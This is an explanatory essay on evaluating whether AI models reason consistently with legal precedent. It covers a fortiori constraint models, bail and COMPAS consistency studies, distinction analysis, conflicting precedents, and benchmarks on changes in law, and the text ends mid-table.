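Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, use disputes over trade secrets, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential information. Five of their factors are enough for an example, three favouring the plaintiff (p) and two favouring the defendant (d):

- p1: The defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff.
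- p2: The plaintiff had taken security measures.
- p3: The defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees.
- d1: The plaintiff had voluntarily told outsiders the secret.
- d2: Competitors can reverse-engineer the product.

Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases.

Suppose a court found for the plaintiff in a case with p1, p2 and d1. It must have thought that the deceit and the security measures together outweighed the disclosure. The court assigned no weights, so nobody can work out how it would decide most of the other 31 cases. But if the next case has the same three factors plus a bribe, the plaintiff's position is even stronger, and a court that follows the precedent must find for the plaintiff again. The a fortiori constraint is the rule that a side must win any case at least as strong for it as one it has already won.

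Let Y be the precedent and X the new case. Write pro(·) for the factors in a case that favour the side that won the precedent, and con(·) for the factors that favour the other side. The same side must win X if

pro(Y) ⊆ pro(X) and con(X) ⊆ con(Y).

In the example, X must contain p1 and p2, must not contain d2, and may contain p3, d1, both or neither. That leaves 4 of the 32 cases. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, calls this account of precedent the result model.

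An evaluator can use the constraint even without a real precedent. Liu and colleagues restate it as a condition on any classifier, meaning any system that assigns outcomes to sets of factors. If the classifier decides for the plaintiff on some facts, it must do the same on all facts at least as strong for the plaintiff, and likewise for the defendant. The model's answer to one question can therefore serve as the precedent for another. The 32 cases form 496 pairs, of which 211 are comparable, meaning one case is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the other. A model fails on a comparable pair if it decides the weaker case for the plaintiff and the stronger one for the defendant. With ten factors, only about 11% of pairs are comparable, so it is better to construct comparable pairs than to draw pairs at random.

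A model that finds for the plaintiff in all 32 cases passes all of these tests, but it would fail tests derived from real decisions for both sides. Suppose another court found for the defendant in a case with p1, p2, d1 and d2. The first precedent alone permits the model to change its answer when d2 is added to the original facts, but the two precedents together require it to.

### When the court gives its reason

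Courts usually explain their decisions, and an explanation can settle more cases than the result does. Suppose the court in the first case said that the deceit alone was enough for the plaintiff to win despite the disclosure. That would mean the court ranked p1 above d1 and the security measures made no difference. A later decision for the defendant in a case with only p1 and d1 would imply the opposite ranking.

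Horty's reason model captures this by recording the court's reason, U, along with the factors and the outcome. U is a set of factors favouring the winner, and the condition becomes

U ⊆ pro(X) and con(X) ⊆ con(Y).

If p1 is the reason, the precedent settles any new case that contains p1 and lacks d2, whether or not the other three factors are present. That covers 8 of the 32 cases, including the 4 that the result model settles. The next table shows how edits to the precedent's facts affect the label.

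| Edit to the precedent's facts | Change of winner, result model | Change of winner, reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Add the bribe (p3) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Remove the disclosure (d1) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Remove the security measures (p2) | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Remove the deceit (p1) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Add reverse engineering (d2) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Add both the bribe and reverse engineering | Permitted | Permitted |

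An evaluator can use the same software for both models. Van Woerkom's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, shows how to turn a reason-model case into a result-model case by deleting the winner's factors that were not part of the reason. Deleting p2 from the precedent leaves p1 and d1, and the result model then settles the same 8 cases.

The four extra invariants are only as reliable as the evaluator's reading of the judgment. If the court emphasised the deceit but also relied on the security measures, an AI may properly change its answer when the measures are removed, and the check would wrongly flag the change as an error. When the judgment is unclear, the result model is the safer choice. Under either model, the evaluator can also face conflicting precedents, or a difference that a court might treat as grounds for distinguishing the case.

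### Factors that the file does not mention

So far, every factor has been either present or absent, but real files and most prompts leave some factors open. If a prompt doesn't specify whether competitors can reverse-engineer the product, the evaluator cannot assume that they can't.

Van Woerkom handles this by marking each factor as true, false or unknown. A precedent settles a new case only if the new file establishes every point that helped the winner, including the absence of factors on the other side. So if the earlier court knew that nobody could reverse-engineer the product, the new file must establish that too. Van Woerkom proves that once a file meets these conditions, filling in its remaining gaps cannot undo the result. Adding d2 to the original facts can still free a court from the precedent, but only because it changes a stated fact, from "cannot be reverse-engineered" to "can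 be", instead of filling a gap.

The evaluator therefore needs to state in the prompt that the other side's factors are absent. If the prompt does not mention reverse engineering, the a fortiori constraint does not apply, and a model that finds for the defendant has not violated it.

More debatably, the thesis ignores factors that were unknown in the precedent, on the ground that the court reached its decision without them. Under this rule, if the earlier court did not know whether competitors could reverse-engineer the product, the precedent would still bind in a later case where they clearly can. A defendant could reasonably object that no court has yet weighed that factor. An evaluator who wants to avoid false alarms should permit a change of answer in such cases.

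### From factors to quantities

Many legally relevant facts come in degrees. Researchers who model precedent call such a fact a dimension, meaning a set of possible values ordered by how strongly they favour one side. The number of prior convictions is a dimension, and a higher number favours a finding that someone is likely to reoffend. Age is another, but lower values favour that finding because people tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older.

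The a fortiori constraint carries over directly. A new case must have the same outcome as the precedent if it supports that outcome at least as strongly on every dimension. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 30-year-old with five prior offences who was judged to be at high risk of reoffending. A 24-year-old with ten must then count as high-risk too. The precedent doesn't settle the case of a 24-year-old with four, who is younger but has fewer offences.

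The reason model is harder to extend to dimensions. In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty reports that a natural extension imposed only the a fortiori constraint and so collapsed into the result model, and he proposes a repair. In *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken criticises Horty's approach and a rival one, and offers an alternative. Until researchers settle this, the result model is the more dependable source of checks that involve quantities.

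Even the result model assumes that each dimension favours the same side whatever the values of the others. Van Woerkom and colleagues use an example from Prakken and Sartor to show how this assumption can fail. Rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. If two legal considerations interact like this, the a fortiori constraint rules out changes that are correct.

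### The bail experiment

Fluri and colleagues applied this kind of ordering to bail. They took records of 1,560 suspects from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Florida. Each record gave the suspect's sex, age, current charge, number of prior crimes, and number of juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges (a felony is the more serious class of crime). For each suspect, the researchers wrote five versions with a worse criminal record and five with a milder one. They changed one or two items in each version, by adding or removing earlier offences or by swapping the current charge between a felony and a misdemeanour. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each person should be released on bail.

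If the model refuses bail, it should also refuse when the record is worse, and if it grants bail, it should also grant it when the record is milder. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5%.

The paper's appendix gives a less dramatic breakdown of these cases than its main text, which describes them as cases in which a worse record changed a decision to refuse bail. That description suggests that 78 people would have been granted bail if they had committed more crimes.

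| Violation | Lowest randomness | Moderate randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal became a grant | 3 | 1 |
| Grant became a refusal | 7 | 1 |
| Involved an undecided answer | 68 | 19 |
| Suspects with a violation | 78 (5.0%) | 21 (1.35%) |

Most of the violations involve an undecided answer. Fluri and colleagues count a change from "no" to "undecided" as a move in the wrong direction when a suspect's record gets worse, and the prompt did tell the model to answer yes or no. But the model may be leaving the decision to a judge, which a more serious record could justify. The ten complete reversals are much better evidence of error. They affect 0.6% of suspects, and since each suspect had ten altered records, the share of pairs with a reversal is probably lower still.

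The researchers suggest that the rate was low because the records contained so few items, which lets a model follow a simple and mostly consistent rule. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a classifier to read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict whether the court had found a violation. When they paraphrased the one fact that the classifier weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier one, because the classifier was a different kind of model and the researchers chose the facts most likely to cause failures. But the results do suggest that a low failure rate on short, structured records is weak evidence of how a model will handle full case files.

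GPT-3.5-turbo is many generations old, so its 5% failure rate in the bail test is not an estimate of how often a current model would fail. The test's design is still useful, as long as people agree about which record is worse.

### Whether a worse record could justify bail

That agreement needs testing, because the check is valid only if a worse record can never be a reason to release someone. Fluri and colleagues saw part of the problem. Earlier studies had asked whether the person would reoffend within two years, but the researchers pointed out that, past some point, an additional crime could conceivably lower the true probability. They therefore asked about bail instead, reasoning that it would be unfair and illogical to grant someone bail for having committed more crimes.

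This is a good reason to prefer the bail question, but it is not conclusive. A reversal would be legally proper only if the worse record added a fact that favours release and that the law recognises as relevant. This could happen in at least three ways.

The purpose of bail is to make sure that defendants return for trial. In the bail example that van Woerkom uses throughout the thesis, a risk of reoffending counts against release, but a history of appearing in court counts in favour. Someone with an additional conviction has been through an additional prosecution. If the file showed that this person attended every hearing, a court could properly treat the longer record as evidence of reliability.

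The added offence could also change the suspect's legal position. If the suspect is already serving a prison sentence for it, a court might see no need to refuse bail on the new charge, because the suspect will stay in custody anyway.

The third possibility arises from swapping the current charge. Felonies are more serious than misdemeanours as a class, but a court deciding on bail may care about a particular danger. A suspect charged with the misdemeanour of breaching a protection order might pose a more immediate threat to someone than a suspect charged with felony theft. The two charges may also fall under different bail rules, so the edit would change the governing rule as well as the facts.

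The first two possibilities don't justify GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, because the prompt gave only the number of earlier crimes, not court attendance or current sentences, and told the model to reason only from the information provided. Ordering such records by number of convictions is about as sound as any ordering in law. Swapping charges gives a less reliable ordering, and because the published counts don't separate swaps from the other edits, some of the 78 violations may be false alarms. A new version of the test should change only the number of earlier crimes, or swap charges only within a single type of crime, such as theft of a smaller or larger sum. The prompt should also state that the suspect's record of court attendance is the same in both versions.

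### Measuring consistency across a whole set of decisions

An evaluator can apply the same idea to decisions that already exist. The ProPublica data also include scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts and agencies use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its developer keeps the formula secret, so outsiders cannot inspect it for errors. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) treats each defendant's record and score as a decided case and checks the cases against one another.

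Because COMPAS produces scores instead of verdicts, the constraint sets upper and lower limits. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence has a score of 5 out of 10, and a 20-year-old man with four prior offences has a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two prior offences is at least as high-risk as the first person on every dimension and no higher than the second on any, so her score should be between 5 and 8. The researchers' measure is

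consistency = cases whose score violates no limit set by the other cases / all cases.

COMPAS scores a person's risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of failing to appear in court. It also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on these scores. Each risk score comes in a raw form and as a decile, a number from 1 to 10 that shows how the raw score compares with those of a reference group. Van Woerkom later repeated the analysis for the thesis with a fuller version of the data.

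| COMPAS output | Inputs in the comparison | Consistency, 2024 paper | Consistency, 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw risk scores | Age, criminal history and a few others | 0% | 0% |
| Supervision level | Raw risk scores | 84% | 81% |
| Supervision level | Decile risk scores | 100% | 100% |

Van Woerkom argues that the 0% is more likely to result from missing information than from arbitrary risk scores. The developer has said that COMPAS uses regression, which typically multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Any formula of this kind must score 100%, because if one defendant is at least as high-risk as another on every input, each term in that defendant's sum is at least as large, and so is the total. The thesis proves this for generalised linear models, a broad class of formulas that can also transform the total, as long as the transformation never switches direction.

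The proof assumes that the evaluator has every input, but the public data lack several that COMPAS uses. Suppose the 25-year-old woman scored only 4, below the 30-year-old's 5. This would appear to violate the constraint, but the reoffending score also depends on a measure of drug problems that is not in the data. If the older woman's drug score were 8 and the younger woman's were 4, neither would be at least as high-risk as the other on every input, so there would be no violation. Other researchers have suggested that COMPAS does not treat age in this simple way, and we cannot tell from a consistency of 0% which explanation is right.

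For the supervision level, consistency rose from 84% to 100% when deciles replaced raw scores. This was unexpected, because the thesis proves that making inputs coarser can never increase consistency. Coarser inputs should make more defendants count as equal or comparable, which creates more opportunities for conflict. Consistency rose here because the deciles do not always follow the order of the raw scores. One man has a raw reoffending score of 0.14 and a decile of 7, while another has a raw score of 0.11 and a decile of 8.

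The 2024 paper described this as an error in the data, but the thesis concludes that the developer compared defendants with different reference groups. Van Woerkom reconstructed the groups from the conflicts and found that the reoffending scores must come from at least three of them. Some of these groups were more than 99.5% male, even though the method used no information about sex. A manual for the New York version of COMPAS describes a way of calculating the supervision level that matches the Florida data and would explain why the deciles give the better result. The recommendations appear fully consistent when the comparison uses the numbers that the program probably used.

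An evaluator testing a language model has the advantage of seeing the case-specific information the model receives, because it is in the prompt. A violation therefore can't be due to a drug score that only the model saw. A perfect consistency score would still prove little, because a formula that gave enormous weight to age and almost none to criminal history would also get one.

### Which kinds of data fit the constraint

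In their journal article, van Woerkom and colleagues tested the constraint on a wider range of datasets with two possible outcomes. Most of the datasets were artificial and labelled by a known rule, so the researchers could see why the constraint fitted or failed. The table shows results for the version in which a logistic regression determined which side each dimension favours.

| Data | Cases | Consistency |
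|---|---|---|
| Whether people in the COMPAS data reoffended | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| The same outcomes, using only age and prior offences | 1,342 | 4.2% |
| Predictions from a simple rule about age and prior offences | 907 | 100% |
| Duty to pay damages under Dutch law, every combination of ten facts | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Eligibility for a fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 48.5% |
| The same benefit without the conditions on sex, type of patient and distance | 96,348 | 100% |

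The first three rows use overlapping data and differ mainly in what the label represents. Whether someone reoffended is an event, and events don't have to follow precedent. A middle-aged woman with no prior record may reoffend when younger people with longer records do not. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with predictions from a rule, such as "anyone with more than three prior offences will reoffend", consistency rose to 100%. The a fortiori constraint therefore suits judgments about people much better than their later behaviour.

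The welfare benefit shows what happens when a dimension favours different sides in different cases. It helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. The applicant must live within a certain distance of the hospital if the spouse is an inpatient, and beyond that distance if the spouse is an outpatient, so no single order for distance is right for both groups. More than half the cases count as inconsistent, even though the labels follow the benefit's rules perfectly. After the researchers removed the conditions on distance, type of patient and sex, and applied the same pension age to everyone, every case was consistent.

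The Dutch example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Breach of a statutory duty can help to show that the defendant acted wrongfully, but it defeats the claim if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. Treating a breach as favourable to the defendant makes 14 of the 1,024 cases inconsistent, which matches the published 98.6%. Treating it as favourable to the claimant would make 70 inconsistent. All the cases are correctly decided, so these inconsistencies are all false alarms. An evaluator can prevent them by comparing only cases that match on whether there was a breach and what the statute was for.

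### How much inconsistency real decisions show

None of these percentages measures how often judges contradict themselves. A program produced the COMPAS scores, formulas produced the labels for the Dutch and welfare cases, and the reoffending data record events.

The measure would also be hard to interpret if applied to judges' decisions, because it counts a case as inconsistent if it conflicts with even one other case. In the reoffending data, one 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who committed another crime puts about 2,300 people who did not reoffend, 39% of the dataset, in conflict with the constraint. The result also depends on how many cases there are to compare. If each case had 1,000 comparable cases, and each comparison had an independent 0.5% chance of revealing a conflict, fewer than 1% of cases would count as consistent. A set of decisions in which very few pairs conflict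 can therefore score close to zero. For this reason, the 0% for COMPAS and the 5% failure rate in the bail experiment don't show that GPT-3.5-turbo was the more coherent of the two.

Using real judgments would also bring back the problem of missing inputs. A judge hears witnesses and arguments that a researcher's list of factors leaves out, so two decisions that seem to conflict may differ in a way nobody recorded.

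For a fairer human baseline, the evaluator could give judges or lawyers the same written records as the model, with related versions far enough apart that they do not notice the connection, and then compare the share of pairs on which the people and the model break the ordering. If experienced judges often broke it on the same pairs, the evaluator should first suspect the ordering, since the judges may see a reason for release that its author missed. If the ordering holds up, those reversals are errors whether a judge or a model makes them, and the human rate shows only how common such errors are among people.

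## Deciding whether a difference between cases justifies a different result

A precedent settles a later case only if that case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one. In any other case, a court or a model may reach a different result if it has a good enough reason. The evaluator then has to judge that reason, which is usually either that the facts differ in a way that matters or that the law has changed.

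### Which differences count

A difference between a new case and a precedent is a distinction if a lawyer can offer it as a reason for a different outcome. Two early computer programs made this idea precise. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO in the 1980s to produce arguments about trade secrets, and Vincent Aleven and Ashley later built CATO to teach law students to argue from cases. The programs generated the debate that the two sides could have but, as Prakken notes, did not compute a winner.

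Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned CATO's approach into rules that software can apply. A factor is a distinction in either of these situations:

- It favours the side that won the precedent, and the new case lacks it.
- It favours the side that lost the precedent, and only the new case has it.

Other differences don't count as distinctions because they only strengthen the earlier winner's position. The a fortiori constraint therefore applies exactly when there are no distinctions. Even one trivial distinction lifts the constraint, so the evaluator also needs a way to tell which distinctions matter.

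### A trade secrets example

Zhang and colleagues work through two cases. In the precedent, a company sued a former employee over a trade secret and lost because it had no security measures. In the new case, another company is suing a former employee. It had no security measures either, and it had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but this employee knew the information was confidential.

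The defendant won the precedent. The new case has two factors that the precedent lacks: the waiver, which favours the defendant, and the employee's knowledge, which favours the plaintiff. Only the employee's knowledge is a distinction, because it favours the side that lost the precedent.

CATO judges how much the knowledge matters by using a hierarchy that links factors to more general legal concerns, and those concerns to the issues a court must decide. The employee's knowledge supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which bears on whether there was a confidential relationship. The missing security measures belong to another branch, which covers the plaintiff's efforts to keep the information secret and therefore whether it was a trade secret at all.

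The plaintiff's lawyer can emphasise the distinction by showing that the employee's knowledge supports notice of confidentiality, which nothing in the precedent did. The defendant's lawyer can play it down only by finding another factor in the precedent that supported the same concern or issue, and there is none. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down, so the employee's knowledge is significant.

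Now suppose the employee in the precedent had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the hierarchy counts this as support for a confidential relationship. The earlier plaintiff had support on that issue and lost anyway, so the new employee's knowledge is a much weaker reason for a different result and is no longer significant. An evaluator can give a model both versions of the precedent to see whether it notices this change.

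The result also depends on how strong the links in the hierarchy are. If a factor's path to a concern includes a weak link, an opposing factor in the same case can block its support if that opposing factor has a strong path to the concern. In the example, the waiver counts only against the plaintiff's efforts at secrecy. A lawyer might argue that it also undermines notice, because an employee whose employer has waived confidentiality has less reason to treat the information as secret. If the waiver had a strong link to notice and the employee's knowledge had a weak one, the waiver would block the knowledge's support for notice, and the precedent would have no significant distinction.

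Both the hierarchy and the calculation therefore need to be defended. Ashley and Aleven (1997), in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases*, based CATO's hierarchy on the purposes of trade secret law, and lawyers can disagree about those purposes.

A significant distinction lets the court depart from the precedent, but it doesn't decide the new case. The plaintiff in the example must still overcome the waiver and the missing security measures, so the evaluator should label a change of winner as permitted, not required. If the defendant can play down every distinction, the evaluator should investigate a different result, but it isn't automatically an error.

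### How well models judge distinctions

Zhang and colleagues tested models on three tasks with 253 instances each. Every instance had two cases with four factors each, and a program computed the correct answer from the rules. The first task was to list the distinctions, the second was to analyse whether one distinction could be emphasised or played down, and the third was to list all the significant distinctions. An answer to the third task counted as correct only if the whole list was right. The prompts supplied definitions, a procedure and an example.

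| Model | Listing distinctions | Analysing one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the table is a better guide to which steps are hard than to what current systems can do.

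Small errors add up when the whole list has to be right, but this explains only part of the drop in the last column. Suppose each list required four independent judgements, and a model got each one right as often as it did in the second task. Qwen3 with reasoning would then get 38% of the lists right, close to its actual 34%. GPT-5 would get 72%, three times its actual score.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. When a distinction is a factor that only the new case has, the prompt's instructions are to look in the precedent for another factor that supports the same concern, but the rule in the published worked example is to look in the new case. If the answer key or the example in the prompt used the worked example's rule, models would lose marks for following the written instructions. An evaluator who reuses the test should first settle which case the model is supposed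 to search.

Most of the models also reasoned for longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning for its wrong answers and 3,081 for its correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly fewer for its wrong answers. An evaluator should therefore not treat a long, thorough explanation as evidence that the answer is right. These results don't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because difficult questions probably take longer and also produce more errors, and Qwen3 did far better with reasoning than without it.

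### Accepting a model's account of why two cases differ

Every model listed the distinctions perfectly, but judging which ones mattered was difficult. So when a model reverses its answer and points to a real difference between the cases, it still has to show that the difference justifies the new answer.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 120B. In the new case, the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. The model concluded that this difference was significant because nothing in the precedent supported the same issues. It overlooked that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported one of those issues in a different way. The model's explanation is concise and orderly, and a reader who didn't check the precedent would probably accept it.

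An evaluator can ask the model which factor differs, which side that factor favours, which legal concern it affects, and what else in the other case affects that concern. The evaluator can check the first two answers against the inputs. Checking the other two requires a hierarchy, or two lawyers who answer the same questions without seeing the model's response.

Even a sound explanation may not be what led the model to its answer, so researchers have started looking for legal factors in models' internal activity. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, gave three small open models short passages, nearly 7,000 of which expressed one of CATO's 26 factors. They trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the models' activity, and these almost always ranked passages with the factor above passages without it. But a classifier given only the words and word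 pairs in the passages did almost as well, so the models' activity may reflect vocabulary rather than a legal concept.

The researchers also looked for a single internal feature that tracks each factor. For the smallest model, they list the same feature number for two factors, that the information could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant actually did reverse-engineer it. A court needs to distinguish these because a defendant who could have reverse-engineered a product may have bribed an employee instead. These methods may eventually help an evaluator see whether a model registered a fact, but this experiment did not test whether the models use the factors to reach a decision.

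### When precedents conflict

Sometimes the facts give no reason for a different result, but two precedents require opposite outcomes. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example with three cases:

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security measures | Reverse engineering possible, secret disclosed | Plaintiff |
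| 2 | Security measures, deceit | Reverse engineering possible | Defendant |
| 3 | Security measures, deceit | Reverse engineering possible, secret disclosed | Not yet decided |

Case 3 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as Case 1 and at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, so the a fortiori constraint requires both sides to win. To resolve the conflict, Di Florio and colleagues add information that the factors leave out about which court decided each case and when.

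Their model is based on the courts of England and Wales, where higher courts bind lower ones. A court overrules a precedent when it decides a relevant case the other way and has the authority to do so. A higher court can overrule a lower one, and the Supreme Court can overrule itself, but the Court of Appeal must follow its own decisions. If a court goes against a binding precedent without the authority to overrule it, the model treats the decision as *per incuriam*, meaning made in ignorance of binding authority.

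Suppose Case 2 came after Case 1, there are no other precedents, and Case 3 is now before the Court of Appeal. The correct result depends on who decided the first two cases:

| Court in Case 1 | Court in Case 2 | Effect of Case 2 | Winner of Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal | County Court | Not binding | Plaintiff |
| Court of Appeal | Supreme Court | Overrules Case 1 | Defendant |
| Supreme Court | Supreme Court | Overrules Case 1 | Defendant |
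| Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | *Per incuriam*, so the court may disregard it | Plaintiff |

The result in Case 3 also depends on which court hears it. Di Florio and colleagues assume that a lower court cannot disregard a higher court's decision for being *per incuriam*. They cite *Cassell v Broome*, in which the Court of Appeal remained bound by such a decision of the House of Lords. If the High Court were hearing Case 3, it would be bound by both decisions in the last row. The model's tie-break favours the higher court's decision, or the later decision if both come from the same court, so the defendant would win.

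Reinstatement also happens between precedents. Suppose the Court of Appeal overrules a High Court decision, but in doing so contradicts an earlier Supreme Court decision. The Court of Appeal had no authority to contradict the Supreme Court, so its decision loses its overruling effect and the High Court's decision binds again.

These results depend on how accurately the model describes the courts. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) used an earlier version of the model, in which the Supreme Court was bound by its own decisions unless it met the conditions for overruling itself, such as sitting in a larger panel than usual. A decision that looks *per incuriam* may also rest on a distinction that nobody recorded as a factor.

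When the evaluator doesn't know the courts or dates, a conflict between precedents still leaves some constraint. The philosopher Ilaria Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), develops a suggestion of Horty's that a court must not add new conflicts to those that already exist. As in the reason model, each decision ranks the court's reason above the opposing factors. Let Γ be the case base, inc(Γ) the pairs of reasons that it ranks both ways, and c the new decision. The court may make the decision if

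inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

Suppose one court found for a plaintiff because of the defendant's deceit, in a case that also involved security measures and a disclosure. Another found for a defendant because of a disclosure, in a case that also involved deceit and possible reverse engineering. The two courts ranked deceit and disclosure in opposite ways. A new case has all four factors. Under Canavotto's rule, the court may find for the defendant by citing the disclosure and the possible reverse engineering together. Citing the disclosure alone isn't enough, because the first decision implies that deceit and security measures together outweigh disclosure, and the second doesn't contradict that. By the same reasoning, the court may find for the plaintiff by citing the deceit and the security measures together, but not the deceit alone.

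Either side can therefore win, so an evaluator can detect a violation only by asking for the reason as well as recording the winner. Canavotto proves that the rule always permits at least one decision and never requires a court to decide for both sides, so the evaluator can apply it to any set of precedents, however inconsistent.

### Scoring answers from before and after a change in the law

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to decide the same facts twice, once under the law before an overruling and once under the law after it. If the overruling reverses the result, the model must change its answer. Scoring the two answers as inconsistent would repeat the mistake of the false rule about guilt, because the model could pass only by getting one of them wrong. The evaluator should mark each answer against the law that governed it, and count an unchanged answer as a missed revision.

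The date that determines the governing law depends on the kind of law. In the models of precedent above, it is the date the court decides the case, because the court must follow the precedents that bind it at that time. For statutes, it is generally the date of the events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, give the example of a dispute over a 2016 guarantee that reaches judgment in 2023. A new statute took effect in 2021, but the older law may still govern the guarantee. There are exceptions, such as when the new law fills a gap in the old one, so it is safest to state both dates and any transitional rule.

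Models often misjudge whether a difference between cases justifies a different result. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. They gave samples to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which provisions applied. A provision counted as correct only if the model also chose the right version. Every model scored above 0.70 out of 1 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the older statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the new code where the old law governed.

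The models seemed able to recall the law they failed to apply. They scored at least 88% on questions about which statute a provision came from, and above 80% on questions about when each version applies. A short reminder to consider the timing of events raised GPT-5.4's score on older cases from 0.24 to 0.42 at its high reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6's reached only about 0.1.

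A model that prefers newer rules would tend to apply the new code to both halves of a dated pair and give the same answer twice, so it would pass a check that required identical answers. The same model can also make the opposite mistake and apply rules that the legislature has since replaced. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 312 questions about German statutes to test for both problems.

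### Whether models recognise authorities that no longer hold

A model can't handle an overruling correctly if it doesn't recognise one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models recognise overrulings, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which earlier decisions it overruled. GPT-5 named all of them in 71% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. GPT-5 did better on overrulings since 1954 (82%) than on the 17 from before 1882 (35%).

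The researchers also asked directly whether the later case overruled the earlier one, and then whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time on the first question and 100% on the second. Qwen3 scored 1% and 97%. A model that always answered "no" would score 0% and 100%, so the second score is informative only alongside the first.

Most later decisions that treat a precedent unfavourably do something milder than overrule it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, asked models to classify how courts had treated a precedent in 239 real citations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable broad category 79.1% of the time, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would score 65%, because that category was acceptable for 156 of the citations. The same model missed 30% of the citations in which a court had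 overruled or otherwise invalidated the precedent, or recognised that another court had done so. Experts accepted more than one detailed label for more than 19% of the citations, so a consistency check should not penalise a model for switching between acceptable labels.

With legislation, a model may also be given false information about what is in force. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Each model answered from memory, then with the true legal texts, and then with texts that the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer. They changed details such as dates, scope and the relations between provisions.

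| Model | From memory | With the true texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered texts led most models to wrong answers. On questions about explicit repeal, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98.8% with the true texts and 7.1% with the altered ones.

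Molfetta and colleagues interpret this as excessive deference to authority and argue that larger models are more prone to it. The evidence on size is mixed, since Qwen3 8B was slightly less affected by the altered texts than Qwen3 4B. The problem extends beyond law to medical questions, where altered texts lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 86.9% to 18.8%.

It is also unclear how many of these reversals are reasoning errors. The instructions allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading, but the alterations were designed to be hard to spot. A lawyer who half-remembers a regulation and then reads what looks like its official text has good reason to trust the text over the memory, even if the text later turns out to be false. To test judgement about authority, an evaluator should include a clue that a careful reader could use, such as a repeal that supposedly took effect before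 the repealing law was adopted. If a model ignores the clue and changes its answer, the evaluator can identify the mistake.

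## Investigating a single reversal

When a model reverses its answer on a suspicious pair, one answer to each input is not enough evidence to tell whether the reversal is an error or a proper revision. The model may have answered partly at random, or something other than the new fact may have changed its answer. Even if the evaluator labelled the change as forbidden, the model may have had a good reason for it that the evaluator overlooked. Six steps, taken in order, help separate these possibilities.

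| Step | Points to error | Fits proper revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run each input many times, unchanged | Both inputs get about the same mix of answers, so the reversal was random | The mix differs clearly between the inputs |
| 2. Delete the new fact, then restore it | The answers do not follow the fact | The answers return to the first mix, then to the second |
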